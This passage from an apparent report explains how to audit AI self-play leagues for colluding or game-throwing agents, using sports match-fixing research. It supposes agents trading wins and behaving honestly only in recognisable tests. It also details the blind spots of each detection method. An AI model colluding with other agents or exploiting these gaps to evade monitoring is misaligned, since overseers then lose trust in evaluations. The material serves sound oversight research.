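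*Point Shaving* (Wolfers, 2006) looked for point shaving in 44,120 college games. The test assumed that honest winning margins fall evenly on either side of the spread. A team favoured by 14 should then win by 1 to 13 points about as often as by 15 to 27. Strong favourites had margins in the lower range too often, and Wolfers estimated that players shaved points in about 5% of games with large spreads, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn prof point shaving possibly a factor in tourney* (2006). That came to roughly 500 games between 1989 and 2005.

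Duggan and Levitt compared the same pair of wrestlers with and without a reason to fix the bout. Wolfers compared real games with an assumed pattern of honest play, and the assumption proved doubtful. Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, looked for the same pattern in games where fixing was implausible.

Fixers bet on the underdog, which tends to narrow the spread before the game. Bernhardt and Heston therefore compared 4,350 games in which the spread had widened with 4,956 in which it had narrowed or stayed the same, and found very similar patterns in both groups, according to the University of Illinois article *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving*. They then used team ratings to predict the margin in games between minor teams for which Las Vegas bookmakers offered no bets. Favourites in these games also won by slightly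 less than predicted more often than by slightly more.

Bernhardt and Heston attributed the pattern mainly to honest tactics. A team with a small lead near the end holds on to the ball, which leaves less time for either side to score and keeps the margin small. A team with a huge lead has no need to do this.

Gregory (2017), in *Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments*, tested this explanation by simulation. He estimated the teams' abilities from the first halves of real games, then simulated second halves in which both sides played only to win. When he applied Wolfers's test to these honest games, it estimated that favourites had shaved points in about 7% of the games with the largest spreads, which was statistically indistinguishable from the estimate for real games. When the simulated teams instead tried to score as many points as possible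 on every possession, regardless of the clock, the apparent point shaving almost disappeared.

Diemer and Leeds (2013), in *Failing to Cover*, doubt that honest tactics explain everything. They found that results clustered on both sides of what honest play would predict, as they would if some favourites won by too little and some underdogs lost by too much. They found no suspicious pattern in the season-ending national tournament, where scrutiny is greater and players have more reason to win. *A case study in sports law analytics*, a review of the dispute, argues that honest tactics could largely explain these results too, and concludes that most later studies refute Wolfers.

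Point shaving does happen, but the signs can be in a part of the game that a margin test doesn't examine. The review describes Stevin Smith, a player in a 1994 scandal at Arizona State University, who told investigators that he eased off mainly in defence because poor shooting would be more noticeable. If strong favourites often did this, their opponents should score more than expected, but Borghesi and Dare found that those opponents score less than expected.

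### Tanking for draft picks

Sumo wrestlers and point shavers need a partner who rewards them with money or later wins, but a team in the National Basketball Association (NBA) can benefit from losing even without a partner. Teams take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, and under most versions of the rules a worse record brings an earlier choice or a better chance of one. A team that can no longer reach the playoffs may therefore gain by losing, and doing so deliberately is known as *tanking*.

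Eliminated teams also lose for innocent reasons, such as resting injured players or trying out young ones. In their 2002 study *Losing to Win*, Taylor and Trogdon separated these reasons from deliberate losing by comparing seasons with different draft rules. Eliminated teams lost more often than expected for their quality when losing improved their draft position, but not in a season when every team that missed the playoffs had an equal chance of the first pick. Low morale and trying out young players should have affected teams in that season too.

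The people running a league can make this comparison deliberately by removing the benefit of losing for part of a training run and checking whether the suspicious losses stop. For example, they can choose which agents survive based on games against fixed outside opponents. Like the tanking test, this works even when an agent throws games on its own.

### High-stakes games in a league

To apply the sumo regression to a league, the auditor finds each benefit of winning or losing in the training code and marks the games in which an agent could have obtained it. The term α then represents a pair of specific agent versions instead of a pair of wrestlers. If the agents are still learning, the auditor should compare only games played close together in time.

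| Source of stakes | High-stakes games | Comparison games | Innocent reason for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion threshold | One more win would take an agent over the line | The same versions, with the agent far from the line | An agent that is approaching the line may be improving quickly |
| Selection deadline | The last games before weak agents are replaced | The same versions, earlier in the cycle | The agents have trained for longer by the deadline |
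| Known evaluation | Rounds that the agents can recognise as tests | Identical rounds without the signs of a test | Evaluations may turn off random exploration |

Agents that trade wins during ordinary training might play honestly in rounds that look like tests, as sumo wrestlers appear to have done when match-fixing was in the news. If so, developers who checked only those rounds would approve a league in which collusion was common. The auditor should therefore estimate the effect of stakes separately for recognisable tests and for ordinary rounds.

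Smaller effects take more games to detect. If A beats B in half of their ordinary games and 65% of the games that decide whether A survives, the difference is about three standard errors with 200 games of each kind. An effect of 5 points would need about 1,800 games of each kind to be equally clear. Few pairs play that often near a deadline, so the auditor can either pool many pairs or replay frozen versions with the stakes included in the input.

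The regression can't detect collusion that doesn't vary with the stakes. If B throws 30% of its games against A whatever the stakes, α absorbs the thrown games and A appears to be the stronger player. The test also misses a deal in which both agents throw games at moments the auditor hasn't marked as important, so it depends on a thorough list of incentives.

Auditors can test agents whose inputs contain no sign of the stakes, a check that sumo researchers didn't have. If a frozen agent of this kind seems to play differently near a deadline, the likely cause is a flaw in the analysis or something visible in the game that coincides with the deadline, such as a particular opponent's opening.

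### What counts as effort in an AI agent

A network doesn't tire or save its strength for an important game, but other factors can affect how well it plays, much as effort does for a person. A program that searches ahead may have more computing time in some games, and a language model may reason for longer when its prompt describes a game as decisive. Random exploration during training will also make an agent lose some games it could have won. The auditor should record these settings for every game and compare only games in which they match. If the model chooses how long to reason, however, that length is part of its behaviour, and holding it constant could hide a deliberate reduction in effort.

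Taking risks when behind is harder to rule out, because it is often the right way to play. In a simple two-stage model of a contest, Gregory shows why. If the final margin is roughly normally distributed, a player's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{expected margin}}{\text{standard deviation of the margin}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an agent expects to lose by 6 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Its chance of winning is about 27%. A riskier plan lowers its expected margin to −7 but raises the standard deviation to 14, and its chance of winning rises to about 31%. The agent will lose by more on average, and some of the losses will look like deliberate collapses, but it has chosen the better plan.

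For this reason, an auditor should usually test wins and losses rather than margins, unless the agent's reward depends on the margin. Even wins and losses can shift with the stakes when agents play honestly. An agent that needs only a draw to survive may reasonably take fewer risks than one that needs a win, and in a game with many draws this would change both sides' results.

### Placebo thresholds

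Gregory's method of checking the test applies directly to a league. The auditor simulates a season in which the model of honest play generates every result, using the real matchmaker, thresholds and resets, and then runs the detector on it. If the detector reports thrown games in the simulated season, it will also report them in an honest league.

This check is especially important for thresholds because a rule can make results bunch just past them without anyone cheating. Japan's top sumo wrestlers are each scheduled for 15 bouts whatever their record, but an exploiter in a league like AlphaStar's stops and saves a copy soon after its win rate passes 70%, so many records will end just above that line. The auditor should test the results of individual games near the line and use the simulated season to measure how much bunching the rule produces without cheating.

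The auditor can also test *placebo thresholds*, which trigger nothing. If the real threshold is at 70%, the auditor can repeat the test at 60%, 65%, 75% and 80%. An exploiter that is improving quickly will do better than predicted near all of these thresholds, but one whose opponents are helping it over the real threshold should do so only there. With 20 placebos and no real effect, the real threshold would show the largest excess over prediction by chance in about one of 21 audits. This assumes that the 21 thresholds are otherwise alike, so the auditor should choose placebos with similar numbers of games and similar opponents. Thresholds close together share many of the same games, so they are not fully independent checks.

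### Randomised stakes

Whether a wrestler reaches the last day with seven wins depends partly on form, injuries and earlier opponents, so researchers have to adjust for these differences. The people running a league can avoid this problem by assigning the stakes at random. Just before a game between frozen agents A and B, the system randomly decides whether the result will count toward A's survival. Over many games, the high-stakes and low-stakes groups will then differ only in the stakes and in how the agents respond to them.

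The system can also control which agent knows. When A's survival is at stake, it tells neither agent, only A, only B, or both. Suppose each arrangement gets 1,000 games, with these invented results:

| | B isn't told | B is told |
|---|---|---|
| **A isn't told** | A wins 50% | A wins 63% |
| **A is told** | A wins 52% | A wins 65% |

Telling A that it needs the win makes little difference, so extra effort by A can't explain much. Telling B raises A's win rate by 13 points, about six standard errors, which means that B plays worse when it knows A needs the win. Duggan and Levitt had to infer this from return matches, publicity and stables, because they couldn't control what a wrestler knew about his opponent's record.

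A message saying that A's survival is at stake might confuse B, so the test needs two controls. Some games should include an equally long message about something irrelevant, such as which server will store the result, and others should say that B's own survival is at stake. If any message about survival confuses B, it should do worse in both kinds of survival game, but if B is helping A, it should do worse only when A is at risk.

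This test works best with language models, because they can read a message about the stakes without further training. A StarCraft network has never learned what a new input marked "survival game" means, so it would probably ignore it or react arbitrarily. The signal would have to be truthful and present from early in training so that agents could learn what it predicts. This could also teach them when throwing a game would be useful, so it is safer to run the experiment on a separate copy of the league.

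## Testing pairs and groups for traded wins

An auditor who doesn't know which stakes matter to the agents can still search the payoff matrix for pairs or groups with unusual results against each other. This search takes a lot of games, and its simplest version misses any two agents that trade wins evenly.

### How many games a pair needs

Suppose A and B are equally strong, and B throws 10% of its games against A. A wins all of those and half of the rest, so its win rate rises from 50% to 55%. The number of games needed to detect the change is about

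$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where p₀ is the honest win rate and p₁ is the win rate with throwing. The two z values set how often the test accuses an honest pair and how often it catches a guilty one. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842, and n is about 620.

A league of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about 250 honest pairs. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the league at 5% or less. The first z value then rises to about 4.26, and each pair needs about 2,600 games.

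| Share of games B throws | A's win rate | Games to test one pair | Games per pair to test all 4,950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 2,470 | 10,430 |
| 10% | 55% | 620 | 2,600 |
| 20% | 60% | 150 | 650 |

Testing the whole league for 10% throwing would take about 13 million games. If the auditor uses the list of incentives to choose 20 pairs in advance, they can correct for 20 tests instead of 4,950, and each pair needs about 1,330 games. The auditor can also play 620 games per pair, keep the 250 or so pairs that fail the uncorrected test, and give each of those another 1,900 games. This takes about 3.5 million games in total, but a guilty pair has to fail twice, so the chance of catching it drops from 80% to 64%. The second test must use only the new games, because the auditor chose these pairs for their extreme results in the first.

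As with an honest cycle, playing more games can't fix a bad prediction and only makes the false alarm more certain.

### Trades that leave the average at 50%

Suppose A and B each throw 10% of their games to the other. A loses 10%, wins 10% and splits the remaining 80% evenly, so it still wins half, and its average win rate would not reveal the trade however many games were played. But the two agents need some rule for deciding which of them loses a thrown game, and that rule may produce a detectable pattern.

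The simplest rule for trading wins is to take turns. Suppose A and B play in two-game rounds and trade wins in 40% of them, winning one game each. Honest rounds end 1–1 half the time, so trading raises the overall rate to 70%. The auditor could detect this with about 37 rounds, or 74 games.

If the auditor doesn't know how the agents order their trades, the only sign of trading may be win totals that are too even. In 100 honest games, the number A wins has a standard deviation of 5. If the agents trade 40 of the 100 games, 20 in each direction, the standard deviation falls to 3.9. Detecting that drop takes about 50 blocks of 100 games, nearly 70 times as many games as the test based on the known pattern.

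A frozen network that keeps no memory between games can't take turns winning, because it has no record of who won the last game. To trade wins, it would need an input that varies between games, such as its seat. If both agents throw games when they play second, each still wins half overall, but the first player wins more often than in other pairs. A language model with the match history in its prompt can take turns easily. Agents that are still learning can also alternate wins without colluding, if each loss leads the loser to adapt and win the next few games, so the auditor should repeat the test with frozen copies.

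Agents may instead trade wins according to which of them needs one more. Duggan and Levitt found this in sumo, where wrestlers repaid a win at the next meeting. The auditor can count how often the agent with more at stake wins. If that agent wins 60% of the time, about 150 games are enough to detect the pattern, even though A and B each win half of their games overall.

The last trace of collusion is that the colluding agents gain together at the expense of everyone else. Suppose a league of 20 agents regularly replaces its bottom four. Two average agents should survive together in 63% of these replacement rounds. A pair that survived together in 80% of them would stand out after about 45 rounds, although the two might be better than their ratings suggest.

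### Collusion tables

In a game with three or more players, two partners can gain directly at the others' expense. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) measures this with a *collusion table*, which records how much each player's moves helped or harmed every player.

The method needs a value function, V, which estimates what each player will win from any point in the game if everyone follows a fixed reference strategy from there. After each move, the auditor notes how every player's value changed and credits the change to the player who moved. The effect of player k on player j is the sum over all of k's moves:

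$$C(j,k) = \sum_{\text{moves by } k}\left[V_j(\text{after}) - V_j(\text{before})\right]$$

In this invented poker hand, the deal counts as a move by chance. A raises with good cards, and B re-raises with bad ones. C then folds a hand worth playing, B folds too, and A wins the pot.

| Event | Change for A | Change for B | Change for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards dealt | +3 | −4 | +1 |
| A raises | +1 | −1 | 0 |
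| B re-raises | +5 | −3 | −2 |
| C folds | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| B folds | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Final winnings | +11 | −8 | −3 |

Adding up each player's moves gives the collusion table:

| | A's moves | B's moves | C's moves | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | +1 | +6 | +1 | +3 |
| Effect on B | −1 | −4 | +1 | −4 |
| Effect on C | 0 | −2 | −2 | +1 |

Every column adds up to zero because the game is zero-sum. Because of B's moves, B lost 4 chips and C lost 2, and A gained all 6.

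Mazrooei and colleagues compute two scores for each pair from the table. *Total impact* adds the four entries that show the two players' effects on themselves and each other. For A and B that is 1 + 6 − 1 − 4, or +2, compared with 0 for A and C and −7 for B and C. *Marginal impact* measures how much better each player treats its partner than it treats the others on average. For A and B it is (−1 − 0) + (6 + 2), or +7, compared with +1 and −8 for the other pairs. A single hand can't establish collusion, since B might have been bluffing honestly, so the method averages the scores over many hands. It leaves out the chance column because players can't use the deal to collude.

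Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human games with identified colluders, so they used a self-play algorithm to create colluding poker programs that valued a partner's winnings at 90% of their own. Mazrooei (2012) had tried several weights in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*. A colluding pair won about 4 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand at a weight of 30%, about 59 thousandths at 90%, and about 53 thousandths at 99.9%. At the highest weight, once the third player had folded, it made little difference to either partner which of them won, so they played more or less at random.

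The test population had 14 agents, a strong and a weak version of each of seven types, and included two colluding pairs. Every possible trio played a million hands of a shortened form of Texas Hold'em. When the value function came from a strong honest strategy, the colluding pairs ranked first and second among all 91 pairs by total impact. When it came from a weaker strategy, they ranked first and fourth. They ranked second and third by marginal impact in both cases. The weak colluders lost money overall, so a search for suspiciously successful players would probably have missed them.

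The pair with the highest marginal impact wasn't colluding on purpose. Both agents treated whoever sat on their right as a partner, and both lost money. The researchers had included such agents to imitate poor players who seem to collude by accident, and accepted that a person might have to investigate further to clear them. The investigator could do this by changing the seats and opponents, since these agents would help anyone on their right.

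With only 100,000 hands per trio, the colluding pairs still ranked in the top four on both scores. Every pair appears in 12 trios, however, so each pair played 1.2 million hands. Mazrooei and colleagues present the method as a way to decide whom to investigate first, and it doesn't establish whether a particular pair colluded.

The scores don't work for two-player games. Total impact is always zero there, because B gains exactly what A loses from A's moves, and marginal impact needs a third player for comparison. In a two-player league, the auditor would have to compare how much B gains from A's moves with how much A's other opponents gain in their own games against A.

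### Draws among Soviet chess players

The result of a two-player game can still harm outsiders if it counts toward shared standings. The best-known suspected case involves Soviet chess players during the Cold War, though it is only an analogy for AI agents. A win was worth one point and a draw half a point. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) explains that players who drew quickly with each other saved energy for their other games, which was an advantage in long, exhausting tournaments.

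*Did the Soviets collude?* (Moul and Nye, 2009) compares results from international qualifying tournaments with results from Soviet national championships, which a Soviet player was certain to win, so the players had no foreign rival to collude against. The results fit a model in which the Soviet players arranged draws, but not one in which they competed honestly with each other.

Moul and Nye also simulated the five Candidates tournaments from 1950 to 1962, which chose the challenger for the world title. Soviet players won all five. In the simulations, this happened 60% of the time with collusion and 25% of the time without it. The result was therefore 2.4 times as likely with collusion, which is fairly weak evidence. An auditor who began at even odds would raise the probability of collusion to about 71%. An earlier draft put the figure with collusion at 75% instead of 60%, so the estimate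 also depends on how the researchers built the model.

The main objection concerns the ratings used to predict honest play. According to *Calculating Collusion* (2010), a post on a chess history blog, the draft relied on ratings calculated decades later, although Soviet and Western players had rarely played each other. For the 1953 tournament, these ratings made the American Samuel Reshevsky the favourite, with a 27% chance of winning if everyone played honestly and an 8% chance against a cartel. But Vasily Smyslov, who won, had beaten Reshevsky four times since the war without losing to him. The ratings also put the Swede Gideon Ståhlberg level with three leading Soviet players, but he finished last by 3.5 points. If the ratings overrated Western players, the simulations would underestimate how often Soviet players would win honestly.

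The same post objects that the draft left out games involving unrated players, most of them from the Soviet championships. It argues that the stronger player won most of these games, so the remaining games would contain too many draws. But that error alone would make the international draws look less unusual and the test less likely to find collusion. A difference in rules could have the opposite effect. The 1952 Soviet championship barred players from agreeing to a draw before move 30 without the arbiter's consent, which may have prevented some draws that would have been normal abroad.

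At the 1952 chess qualifying tournament near Stockholm, all ten games between Soviet players were drawn, nine of them within 22 moves. Ten draws in a row would happen about once in 10,000 times if honest players of that strength drew 40% of their games, but about once in 35 if they drew 70%. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) analysed 19,453 chess games, about 39% of them drawn, and concluded that a model should let the chance of a draw vary with the players' strength. An auditor who applies the league's average draw rate to its best agents may therefore wrongly suspect them of collusion.

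Hankin (2020), in *A generalization of the Bradley–Terry model for draws in chess*, avoided the disputed ratings by using only the results of the tournament under suspicion. He treated a draw as a third competitor that can "win" the game:

$$P(\text{draw}) = \frac{D}{s_W + s_B + H + D}$$

Here s_W and s_B are the strengths of White and Black, H is the advantage of moving first, and D is the strength of the draw. If both players have strength 1, H is 0.2 and D is 1, they draw 31% of their games. Hankin's software package, hyper2, includes an analysis of another 1962 tournament that gives games between two Soviet players a separate value of D. If that value were 5, those players would draw 69% of their games with each other. The test is whether the separate value fits the results much better than a shared one.

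Hankin found evidence of collusion at the 1962 Candidates tournament in Curaçao, with a p-value below 1 in 100,000. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the extra draws, but the result doesn't show that anyone agreed to them. Tigran Petrosian, Efim Geller and Paul Keres drew all 12 games among themselves, most of them very quickly. Viktor Korchnoi, another Soviet player, later wrote that Petrosian had arranged these draws, according to *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, a review of the testimony. But the journalist Eliot Hearst pointed out at the time that the three had often drawn with one another before. They might have arranged those earlier draws too, which weakens his point.

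Korchnoi and Mikhail Tal, the other two Soviet players there, didn't take part in the quick draws, so nationality was a poor guide to who belonged to the group. An auditor who picked the three players because of their quick draws, and then tested them on the same games, would exaggerate the evidence. It is better to define the group beforehand or test it on new games.

### Searching for groups

Defining a group beforehand also reduces the number of games needed. Suppose four helpers each throw 10% of their games to one leader. If the auditor already suspects these five agents, 155 games for each of the four pairings are enough, or 620 in total. An auditor with no suspects must consider every possible leader and set of four helpers among 100 agents, which gives about 376 million combinations. Even after a Bonferroni correction for all of them, each pairing needs only about 1,280 games, half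 as many as in a search for single pairs. Pooling the four pairings more than makes up for the stricter threshold, provided that all the helpers throw games at a similar rate.

In *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022) searched for colluding groups of human players without predicting who should win. In the video game they studied, 20 teams land on a map and fight until one is left. Some opposing teams had agreed not to attack each other so they could finish first and second. The researchers had two datasets, one of 113,060 matches over three days and one of 44,097 matches over two days.

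Greige and colleagues drew a network linking players who had often appeared in the same matches, as teammates or opponents. Known colluders formed tight clusters. For each pair of opponents, they then recorded how close together the two landed, how far apart they finished, how many matches they shared, how many of those were consecutive, and whether they had also played as teammates. Opponents normally landed about 31,000 game units apart and teammates about 2,000, so opponents who repeatedly landed as close together as teammates were suspicious.

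An algorithm called Isolation Forest searched for unusual pairs by repeatedly picking one of these features and a cut-off at random, then splitting the pairs into two groups. An unusual pair ends up alone after only a few splits. The algorithm flagged 288 pairs in the first set of data and 56 in the second. The game's designers reviewed the 20 most unusual pairs in each set. They judged that 14 were probably colluding in the first set and confirmed collusion by 16 in the second.

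The designers relied mainly on consecutive matches and close finishes, which the algorithm had also used, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than an independent check. Nobody knows how many colluders the algorithm missed. The algorithm also flagged pairs that finished more than 14 places apart on average, which is unusual but the opposite of what colluding teams would want.

Two teams can also finish next to each other repeatedly without colluding. Greige and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.00094 that two random teams would finish next to each other in the top ten in three out of five matches. But among 110,000 pairs with five shared matches each, about 100 would do so by chance. Two strong teams would do so more often than random teams, because both usually survive until late in the match.

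In an AI league, the matchmaker decides who meets whom, so an auditor can learn little about the agents from how often they meet. The auditor could instead check whether two agents share a parent or a training run, or how rarely they attack each other in a game with several players.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the auditor must know | Prediction of honest play | Games needed | What it misses |
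|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of a pair | Who really played | An accurate win rate for that pair | 620 for one pair, 2,600 each for a league of 100, if 10% are thrown | Even trades |
| Order or stakes of a pair's games | The order, the seats, or who needed the win | None for a simple alternation test between equals | Under 100 to several thousand | Trades that follow an unknown rule |
| Collusion table | Every move, in games with three or more players | A reasonable value function | About a million hands per pair in the poker test | Whether the help was deliberate |
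| Draws within a group | The group's members, chosen in advance | A draw rate suited to the players' strength | Few per pair, because the auditor pools them | The difference between an agreement and a shared style |
| Network of contacts | Who met whom, and how they behaved | None, but most players must be honest | As few as three to five per pair | Collusion that most players take part in |

Each method fails if the auditor gets the identities wrong. If a league records 20 copies of one network as 20 unrelated agents, their thrown games will be spread thinly over many pairs. The auditor can find such copies by comparing the exact weights in the match log.

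### When every agent has the same ancestor

Most of these methods compare suspects with honest agents in the same league, but the league may not have any honest agents. AlphaStar's agents all started from networks trained on human games, and population-based training can fill a league with descendants of a single agent. If that ancestor tended to throw games to opponents that needed wins, every agent in the league might inherit the tendency.

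Suppose honest agents in some game would draw 30% of the time, but every agent in a league arranges extra draws and the rate is 60%. A model fitted to the league's results will predict 60%, so the residuals will average zero. An outlier detector will find no unusual pairs, and there will be no honest group to compare against. A value function taken from one of the league's own agents would also rate the arranged moves as normal. The damage to training could still be large, since agents that keep drawing with one another end up with similar ratings, which makes it hard to select the stronger ones.

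Tests that compare a pair with itself still work even if every pair behaves the same way. They can show, for example, that A beats B more often when A needs the win. For the other tests, the auditor needs agents with a different ancestor. If the league's agents draw 60% of their games with one another but only 30% with several outsiders of similar strength, something about the family is responsible.

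Frequent draws between two agents may have a harmless cause, since agents that play alike tend to draw more often even when both try to win. Separately trained agents can also share signals by chance, so the auditor should use outside agents from several families, trained from different starting weights and, where possible, on different data.

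## Examining the moves inside a suspicious game

Most of the tests so far treat each game as a single result. The moves that led to the result can show whether an agent was outplayed or gave away a winning position. In human competition, betting monitors track each side's chance of winning before and during a match, and chess researchers use computer programs to grade individual moves. Both methods are established for people, but it is an inference that they would work for agents in a league.

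### How betting monitors find fixed matches

If a £1 bet on the away team returns £3.33, the odds imply about a 30% chance of an away win, ignoring the bookmaker's margin. Monitors make their own forecast from public information, such as the strength of the teams and, once play starts, the score and the time left. Bettors have the same information, so the forecast and the odds should stay close. A large gap suggests that some bettors have information missing from the forecast, possibly that the match is fixed. Schneier (2010), in *Football Match Fixing*, quotes an account of a fraud analyst watching a game in which the odds implied about an 85% chance for the away team, when it would usually have had about 30%.

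A gap is only a reason to investigate, because an injury or a late change to the team can also move the odds. *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport* (Forrest and McHale, 2019) describes how analysts examine each suspicious match before judging how likely it is that the match was fixed. Heavy betting can keep the odds steady and hide a fix, according to *Integrity at Stake* (Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues, 2026), so some researchers also track how much money people bet on each side.

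Courts have accepted this evidence. In 2015 UEFA, which governs European football, and the monitoring company Sportradar asked Forrest and McHale to evaluate the system they used. The University of Liverpool's *Anti-Match Fixing* says the Court of Arbitration for Sport relied on their findings in 2016, when it upheld the Albanian club Skënderbeu's exclusion from the Champions League. The court called the findings "unrebutted", which suggests that it heard little expert evidence against them. The court later upheld a life ban for Joseph Lamptey, who had refereed a World Cup qualifier between South Africa and Senegal. The evidence in that case combined movements in the odds with specific bad decisions on the pitch.

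### Alerts and false alarms

BriefGlance's *Sportradar's AI Boosts Match-Fixing Detection Amidst Regional Disparities* reports that Sportradar found 1,116 suspicious matches among more than a million events in 2025, and supported 125 sporting sanctions. Sportradar's undated summary, *Driving sport's anticorruption fight*, counts over 7,100 suspicious matches and 50 criminal convictions. Dividing sanctions or convictions by suspicious matches wouldn't give the share of alerts that were correct, because one fix can lead to several sanctions and many real fixes are never proved. In *Why don't statistics reveal when sports matches have been fixed?*, the statistician David Lucy (2016) says the underlying problem is that little data exists on games known to have been thrown.

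Winkelmann and colleagues ran into this problem with 1,097 matches from Italy's second football division. They modelled how much money people would bet on each team in each minute, given the score, red cards and the usual level of interest in the team, and flagged amounts above the 99.8th percentile of the prediction. This produced 195 flags in 174 matches, 16% of the total. The data covered roughly 190,000 team-minutes with bets, so even a threshold this strict would flag a few hundred by chance.

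The backed team won in only 17% of the flagged cases, and betting the same amount each time would have lost 40% of the money staked, compared with a normal bookmaker's margin of about 9%. People who knew of a fix should have done much better. Winkelmann and colleagues found no evidence that the flags reflected match-fixing. Nobody has confirmed a fix in those three seasons, so they couldn't measure how many real fixes the method would catch.

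### The tennis investigation

In 2016 BuzzFeed News and the BBC published an investigation into match-fixing in tennis. For it, the reporter John Templon analysed 26,000 professional matches from 2009 to 2015. In about 11% of them, a player's chance of winning, as implied by the betting odds, moved by more than 10 percentage points before the match. Templon found 15 players who lost these matches more often than the opening odds implied. Four of them had records that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. One player lost 15 of the 16 matches in which bookmakers had cut his chances by at least 10 points.

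The Next Web's *How an algorithm helped global tennis match-fixing investigation* (2016) reports that the analysis covered 39 players and simulated each player's results a million times. If the opening odds were right, four results this extreme would be very unlikely among 39 honest players. But Templon had selected matches in which bettors thought the opening odds were wrong. A player with a 50% chance of winning each of 16 matches would lose at least 15 of them about once in 3,900 times. If bettors correctly lower his chance to 35% because he is injured, he would lose that many about once in 100, and at least one of 39 such players would do so about a third of the time.

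Templon didn't name the players because he had no access to betting accounts, phone data or bank records. According to VICE Sports, critics worked out the players' identities from the published data and found that some of the flagged matches might not have been fixed. Wertheim (2016) describes one possible false alarm, in which a player had a visible blister. Scott Ferguson, formerly of the betting exchange Betfair, was interviewed for the article and still thought that few of the suspicious cases were innocent.

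A review panel set up after the investigation found that alerts about suspicious tennis matches rose from three in 2012 to 240 in 2016, Nutmeg reports. The rise could reflect more betting as well as more fixing, because the International Tennis Federation began selling live scores in 2012, which made it easier to bet during matches. *Forensic Sports Analytics*, which also compared a model's prices with the betting market, estimated only about 23 likely manipulated matches a year.

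### Grading moves with a chess engine

Betting odds can point to a suspicious match, but they can't identify the play that lost it. In chess, a strong program, called an *engine*, can evaluate every legal move in a position. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used these evaluations to predict how often a player of a given strength would choose each move:

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{1/y_i}$$

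Here δ is how much worse move i is than the best move, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is far ahead. The chance of playing the best move is p₀, and the chances of all the moves add up to 1. s measures how well a player distinguishes slightly worse moves from good ones, and c measures how consistently the player avoids bad moves.

Suppose a level position has only two reasonable moves, and the second is 0.65 pawns worse, which the scaling reduces to 0.5. With the values Regan and Haworth fitted for each rating, the model predicts that a player rated 2700 will choose the worse move 14% of the time and a player rated 1600 will choose it 25% of the time. In real games from 2006 to 2009, the 2700 group played the engine's first choice 56.3% of the time, compared with the model's prediction of 56.2%.

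Moves provide much more data than results do. Regan (2012) notes that 50 games contain about 1,500 important decisions. If a model gives a player a 50% chance of matching the engine on each decision, and the player matches it 690 times instead of the expected 750, the shortfall is about 3.1 standard deviations. FIDE, the world chess federation, uses this kind of calculation to look for players who match the engine too often because they are secretly using one. Turk and Polson (*Chess Signatures of Play*, 2026) say that a case usually needs a score of around 4 standard deviations to be flagged.

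The method is less established for detecting deliberate losses. In 2025 FIDE's ethics commission banned the Chinese player Li Haoyu for six months after he lost 13 games in a row. Chessdom's *Li Haoyu with a 6 months worldwide ban* (2025) reproduces the decision. Regan had described the play as a "markedly weak performance", but the commission set his report aside because the investigators hadn't relied on it. The majority based its decision on the results, abnormal moves and how much time Li had left on his clock. The third member dissented, partly because Li had earlier stopped playing for ten years, and quoted Regan's warning that nobody had validated his model for extremely weak play.

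### Value estimates as in-play odds

A league has no bettors, but many agents produce a value estimate after every move, and this resembles odds that change during a match. If an agent's network predicts a reward between −1 and +1 and the game has no draws, the auditor can add 1 and halve the result to get a chance of winning. The auditor can then examine a suspicious pairing in four steps:

1. For each of the agent's moves, record its estimated chance of winning after the move it played and after the best alternative.
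2. Subtract the first from the second, and count the loss as zero if the result is negative.
3. Add up the losses in each game, and mark the moves that account for most of the total.
4. Compare the average total with the same agent's games against other opponents, using positions of similar difficulty.

These three moves come from an invented game:

| Move | Estimate before | After the best alternative | After the move played | Loss |
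|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 22 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 31 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At move 22 the agent's estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.30. The best alternative would have kept it at 0.78, which is 0.48 higher. The estimate also drops sharply at move 31, but no available move would have prevented this, so the agent loses almost nothing by its choice. An auditor who looked only for sudden drops would wrongly suspect move 31 as well as move 22.

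Chance of winning is a better measure of a bad move than pawns, because the same loss in pawns matters much less in a winning position than in a level one (*Game Intelligence*, 2023). *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark that grades language models' chess moves with the engine Stockfish, counts a move as a blunder if it loses 30 percentage points of winning chance, and move 22 lost well over that. However, the benchmark measures ability, and nobody has reported using such grades to look for thrown games in a league.

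Suppose B throws 10% of its games against A, and each thrown game adds 0.5 to B's total loss. If honest totals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the auditor knows B's honest average, the auditor would need about 120 games to detect the difference, compared with 620 if it tested win rates alone. The size of this reduction depends on how accurate the estimates are and how much honest play varies.

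The comparison in step 4 has to allow for how difficult the positions are, because A may be good at creating positions where anyone would make mistakes. The auditor can fit a model like Regan and Haworth's to B's games against other opponents and use it to predict B's losses in the positions it reached against A. Regan and Haworth expected their method to work in other games because it needs only the value of each option and the choice the player made.

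In StarCraft, an agent has too many possible actions for an auditor to evaluate them all. The auditor could instead sample actions from the agent's own policy and from other agents, but might miss the best one. Value estimates that use both players' observations, as AlphaStar's did, may also make a sensible attack look like a blunder if it runs into an ambush the agent couldn't see.

### Value estimates learned from thrown games

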